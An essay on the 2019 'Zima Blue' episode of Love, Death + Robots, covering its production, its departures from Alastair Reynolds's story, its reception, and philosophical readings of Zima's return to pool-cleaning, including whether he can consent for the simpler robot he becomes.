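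Her use of Dick holds up better, but if predictability makes people machine-like, it is hard to explain why Zima warns Carrie about it and then takes up an extremely predictable life, swimming up and down a pool. The best defence is that he chose this life and that nobody who came to Murjek expected it, whereas Carrie's wine orders would have become just as regular without her ever deciding that they should. But that defence works only if a machine can make an exception as well as a person can, and Zima had already shown that he could make a mistake when he got blue paint on a nearly finished canvas.

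## The 2019 film and the dispute over its ending

Robert Valley had to fit about twenty pages into eight or nine minutes of film. He told the entertainment site Collider that he wanted to stay as true to the story as possible, but that many interesting parts had to go. In the film, for example, nobody gets paint on a canvas by accident. The cuts shifted the story's focus from memory to purpose. Most of the argument about the film concerns its last minute, when Zima takes himself apart.

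### Making the film

The film is one of eighteen shorts in the first season of *Love, Death + Robots*, an adult anthology series that Tim Miller created for Netflix. "Zima Blue" was one of Miller's favourite stories. His company, Blur Studio, first asked Valley for stories of his own, turned down the one he sent, and offered him Reynolds's instead. In January 2017, Blur sent the story to Passion Animation Studios, which had worked with Valley before. Passion delivered the final cut on 14 August 2018, and Netflix released the season on 15 March 2019.

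Valley likes to draw long, distorted figures, and his first Zima had huge hands and was eleven heads tall, compared with seven or eight for most adults. He made the proportions more normal but kept the idea of giving Zima the stare of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis and the body of the sprinter Usain Bolt. Choosing the colour also took a while, because Reynolds specifies only a kind of aquamarine.

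### What the filmmakers changed

In the film, Carrie Clay becomes Claire Markham. Carrie is about a thousand years old and depends on the AM, and Zima is partly trying to help her. Claire is a young journalist with no AM and no obvious troubles, so she mostly listens and narrates. Mazin Saleem, reviewing the season for Strange Horizons, complained that the film relies on voiceover and a corny set-up, in which a young woman interviews a reclusive, successful and "unexpectedly handsome" man. That complaint is harder to make about the story, where Carrie thinks Zima's murals are overrated and has her own decision to make.

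In his afterword to *Zima Blue*, Reynolds says the story is about the fallibility of memory. The film leaves out the AM, and nobody in it argues about whether memory should be fallible. Zima's invitation still forbids recording devices, but he never explains his objection to them. The studio's synopsis, in Passion Pictures' *Love, Death & Robots*, instead describes a journey to find "his own truth", which is a fair description of the film without that argument.

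The film also drops the accident with the paint. Instead, a small blue square appears in the middle of one of Zima's murals, and later murals have bigger squares, triangles and circles. The blue looks like an artistic decision until Zima explains where it came from, and then it looks like a compulsion. The film loses Reynolds's idea that Zima could learn something from a mistake that he would never have found by looking for it.

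In the film, the young man who built the robot becomes a Black woman with several robots around the house and a special fondness for this one. She is warmer than he was, and more like a parent than a hobbyist. Kruvko (2024), in *The Representation of Posthuman Subjectivity in Modern Science-Fiction*, argues that Zima's dark skin refers to the history of racial discrimination, because he began as a servant. But the woman he served is Black too, so race doesn't divide owner from robot, and their likeness could just as well suggest mother and child. Valley himself cites Davis and Bolt, an explanation that has more to do with the celebrated artist than with the servant.

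The biggest change is to the ending. In the story, Zima swims for days while the crowd gets bored and leaves. In the film, his body comes apart within a minute and a small cleaning robot emerges from the pieces, as though it had been inside him all along. Anyone who thinks Zima was always a pool cleaner underneath will find this image persuasive, but it doesn't prove that he was. The film's ending also leaves less room for doubt than the story's. In *The Ego Death of Zima Blue*, accidentprone points out that Carrie still visits the pool long afterwards in the story, as do people who suspect that Zima has one last surprise for them.

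### Reception

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Love, Death and Robots* names the film one of two standouts in the first season and one of the few episodes to explore ideas about art, science or society in any depth. Saleem didn't like any of the eighteen episodes, so his review is little help in comparing this one with the others. Hart (2019), in *'Love, Death & Robots' Season 1, Episode 14 Recap*, found the premise intriguing but the ending anticlimactic and a little pointless. He wondered whether that was deliberate, since celebrated art can leave people feeling short-changed. The critics who pack their bags at the start of Reynolds's story feel much the same way.

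The film's reputation has lasted. After the fourth season came out in 2025, the short-film site Short of the Week ranked all 45 episodes and put "Zima Blue" fifth and the series' other Reynolds adaptation, "Beyond the Aquila Rift", second from the bottom. Netflix's own guide, *13 Essential Episodes of Love, Death + Robots* (Pierce, 2025), leaves out "Zima Blue", but five of its thirteen picks came from the season Netflix was then promoting. The guide also quotes Emily Dean, who directed two other episodes, naming the film among those that inspired her.

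Some viewers use the film to argue about art made by AI. John Adkins of the newsletter Animation Obsessive says in The Elysian's *What is the value of art in the age of AI?* that we value art partly for the history of the person behind it. He thinks Zima's public might well have thought less of his work if they had known he was a machine. By Adkins's standard that would have been a mistake, because Zima has a long history and his art is about it.

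Valley told Collider that he would keep his opinion of the film's meaning to himself. He has read all sorts of theories, including one man's conviction that it is about the flat Earth. His producer, Cara Speller, was more open, describing Zima as driven to find out the truth about himself, "even if that ultimately results in the undoing of him".

### The last minute

Before the crowd arrives, Zima tells Claire that he began as the robot that scrubbed this pool, and that Zima Blue was the manufacturer's name for the tiles. He dives in and explains in voiceover that he will slowly shut down his higher brain functions, "leaving just enough to appreciate my surroundings" and "to extract some simple pleasure from the execution of a task well done". He says his search for truth is finished and he is going home. Meanwhile, his body shuts down and breaks up, and the small robot starts cleaning the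 walls in front of a shocked audience.

Valley then cuts to a view from above, where the pool is a blue square on a black screen and the robot is a tiny dark square inside it. Aguilar Alcalá notes that this looks like one of Zima's murals, and that the crowd's camera flashes could pass for stars. In the final shot the robot crosses the blue frame from right to left, mirroring the opening shot, where Claire's ship crosses from left to right.

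So Zima means to keep some kind of mind. The Elysian describes the last machine as "without sentience", which contradicts what Zima says he is doing. That description could still be true, because Zima is only predicting that he will enjoy cleaning, and Valley shows the robot only from the outside. But Valley gives no hint that Zima is lying or mistaken, so it seems reasonable to believe him.

### Does Zima return to his nature?

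Pastoriza makes the plainest case for reading the ending as happy in a student newspaper article, *The Answer To Life In A Shade Of Blue*, which argues that everything functions best when it follows its own nature. In Pastoriza's reading, Zima became intoxicated by achievement and is happy again once he gives up on the mysteries of the cosmos and returns to the pool. Pastoriza thinks people should likewise stop obsessing over progress and be content to be human.

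The theologian Tretter (2024) works out a more careful version in *What Is the Afterlife Like for Robots?*, borrowing the idea of "completion" from another theologian, Wilfried Härle. A completed being may still have flaws, but it can fulfil its purpose unhindered. Tretter thinks that doing one job forever might be completion for a simple industrial robot. He doubts that it would be for a highly complex one, which may need the freedom to develop. It could be if all robots must eventually give up their higher abilities, but he sees problems with that idea.

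Tretter counts Zima the artist among the complex robots, but he puts the film's ending at the simple end of his scale. Zima therefore chooses an afterlife that doesn't suit a complex robot, and going through with it makes him a simple one, which it does suit. Whether the ending is happy depends on whether we count the happiness of the artist who makes the choice or the simple robot who lives with it. Härle's definition may support the happy reading, because it allows a being to give itself a purpose, and Zima now cleans the pool by choice.

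That defence has the advantage of not relying on a claim about Zima's nature. An owner set the robot to clean her pool, and it is hard to see why her wishes should be a guide to what Zima really is. If his nature is whatever his owners put into him, it also includes his awareness and curiosity. *Zima Blue*, a student essay on the film and evolution, compares the owners to selection pressures because they shaped the robot to suit themselves, but adds that evolution has no goal. The owners did have goals, though these were not Zima's own. Tretter himself admits that a robot fulfilled by its assigned task fits too neatly with how people would like machines to behave.

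Zima's account of his origins, reproduced on the film-explanation site This Is Barry, further weakens the appeal to nature. The woman wasn't satisfied with how the first machine cleaned, so she gave it full-colour vision, a brain big enough to model its surroundings and the ability to choose its own cleaning strategies. She then kept using it to test new hardware and software. Before the first of these upgrades, it presumably couldn't have seen that the tiles were blue. The robot that Zima wants to be again is thus already an improved model. It is special because his experience starts there, which is a good reason to feel attached to a place. People feel that way about the houses they grew up in, though nobody designed them to live there. accidentprone objects to comparisons with childhood because no child would want to clean a pool all day, and Zima does want the job as well as the place.

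Kruvko also thinks that Zima returns to himself, but she describes it as a search for freedom. In her posthumanist reading, he rejects the fame of the artist-genius and with it the egoism of the traditional human hero. The difficulty with this reading is that he was a servant and finds his freedom in a servant's work, though Kruvko could answer that nobody owns him now. She also notes that one of his works looks like a blue version of the black monolith in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The monolith leads people to a higher form of consciousness, and Zima gives up something like that when he returns to his earlier self.

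*Zima Blue*, a student essay from New York University, finds a precedent in the Bhagavad Gita, where Krishna teaches that a wise man gives up worldly desires but keeps acting. This explains why Zima doesn't switch himself off. The match isn't perfect, because Zima hopes to enjoy the work, while the Gita's man of renunciation "neither hates nor desires".

### Aguilar Alcalá on lack and labour

Aguilar Alcalá doesn't believe that anyone has a true self to go back to. He starts from the theory of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, in which people become selves by entering into language, but no word finally settles who they are. Every self therefore forms around a gap, which Lacan calls a lack. No earlier, more complete self ever existed, so the lack isn't the result of damage to one.

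A lack feels like a loss, though, because people who sense that something is missing assume they once had it. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, whom Aguilar Alcalá quotes, calls this the melancholic's mistake and adds that it is consoling, since a thing you have lost was at least yours. But nothing the melancholic finds will be the missing thing, so the wanting continues. Lacan thought that desire works this way in everyone, because its real aim is to keep desiring. Art offers one object after another to fill the gap, and Aguilar Alcalá thinks this is why so many artists repeat themselves.

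On this account, Zima's troubles began when his owners made him aware. He felt incomplete, believed he was missing a blue tile and the clear purpose that went with it, and tried to recover both by painting the tile repeatedly, larger each time. *Subject and Memory in "Zima Blue"* (2024), an essay in Portuguese, also describes a melancholy in Zima that fame does not relieve.

Zima's loss of the tiles is real, since he cleaned them for years, but he may be imagining that he was content. He tells Claire that the pool was all he knew and all he needed to know, but also that he finds it hard to remember what he once was. He is claiming that a mind he can barely recall was happy, which is what you would expect from someone who has mistaken a lack for a loss. Aguilar Alcalá quotes the remark about remembering to make a different point, about how Zima tells his own history.

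Aguilar Alcalá then turns to the pleasure Zima expects from his work. Karl Marx argued that production and consumption are a single process, since using things up creates the need to make more. Aguilar Alcalá concludes that under capitalism even leisure keeps the system running, and that workers come to enjoy what exploits them. Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher who combined Marx with Freud, applied this to job satisfaction. He imagined a typist pleased with a perfect transcript, and thought she was either looking forward to a reward or enjoying being a useful part of the machinery. He thought that neither pleasure had anything to do with her own instincts, and that pretending otherwise glorifies dehumanisation. Zima's phrase for what he enjoys, "a task well done", is close to Marcuse's phrase for what the typist enjoys, "a job well done".

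Lacan explains why submission might be enjoyable. Freud called the inner voice of authority the superego, and in Lacan's version it orders people to enjoy their duty as well as do it. Aguilar Alcalá claims that only human beings can take this pleasure, because only they can freely subordinate themselves to a task. He therefore regards Zima's return to the pool as a properly human act. On his reading, Zima finds his freedom too much to bear and uses it to choose what he was programmed to do. Aguilar Alcalá concludes that we should take responsibility for choosing our constraints instead of always asking for more freedom. He also asks what Elon Musk means by freedom when Musk worries about the "degree of freedom" that AI might acquire.

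Marcuse's argument is hard to apply to Zima. The typist's employer profits from her satisfaction, but Zima has no employer or wages, and the film gives no sign that anybody needs the pool cleaned. A follower of Marcuse might reply that Zima has absorbed the task so thoroughly that he no longer needs a boss. That could be right, but then it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone simply likes cleaning.

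A more serious problem is Aguilar Alcalá's claim that "A machine cannot get pleasure from executing a task". If so, Zima's plan fails, because once he becomes a simple machine, nobody is left to feel the pleasure he was saving some of his mind for. Aguilar Alcalá could reply that the robot keeps a trace of the human subject. But in his theory a subject always lacks something, so the robot would soon be searching again, and Zima says that his search is over.

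The easiest repair is to drop the claim about machines. Aguilar Alcalá allows that animals may have a natural satisfaction that humans cannot have because they use language. The robot might have something similar, since Zima asks only for "some simple pleasure". Most of the account of why Zima chooses the pool would still hold. The choice would also work, and he would end up about as content as Pastoriza believes.

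### Can Zima consent for the robot?

Even if Zima chooses freely, he is choosing for a mind that will have no say. Tretter comes closest to addressing this problem when he worries about robots having to give up their higher abilities, but he has in mind a rule for all robots, whereas Zima volunteers.

If the robot is still Zima, as it may be if identity depends on the body, then his decision resembles an advance directive, in which people tell doctors how to treat them if they lose the ability to decide. Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow these earlier wishes because they express a person's view of their whole life. Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient with dementia has present interests, which may have little to do with what they once wanted. Both views support Zima's decision as long as the robot enjoys cleaning. They would conflict only if it were miserable, and Zima may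 not have left it enough mind to do anything about that.

If the robot feels nothing, Zima is ending his own life and deciding only for himself, because the machine in the pool has no interests to protect.

The hardest case is if the robot has feelings but is someone new. Zima can't consent for it, and it can't be asked because it doesn't exist yet. Like the woman who built him, he is then making a mind to keep a pool clean. He makes sure it will like the work, but its contentment can't show that he has treated it fairly, since he put it there. In his favour, he doesn't profit from its labour. But he leaves it as defenceless as he once was. Any visitor with the right tools could start upgrading it again, and it would lack the mental capacity to refuse.
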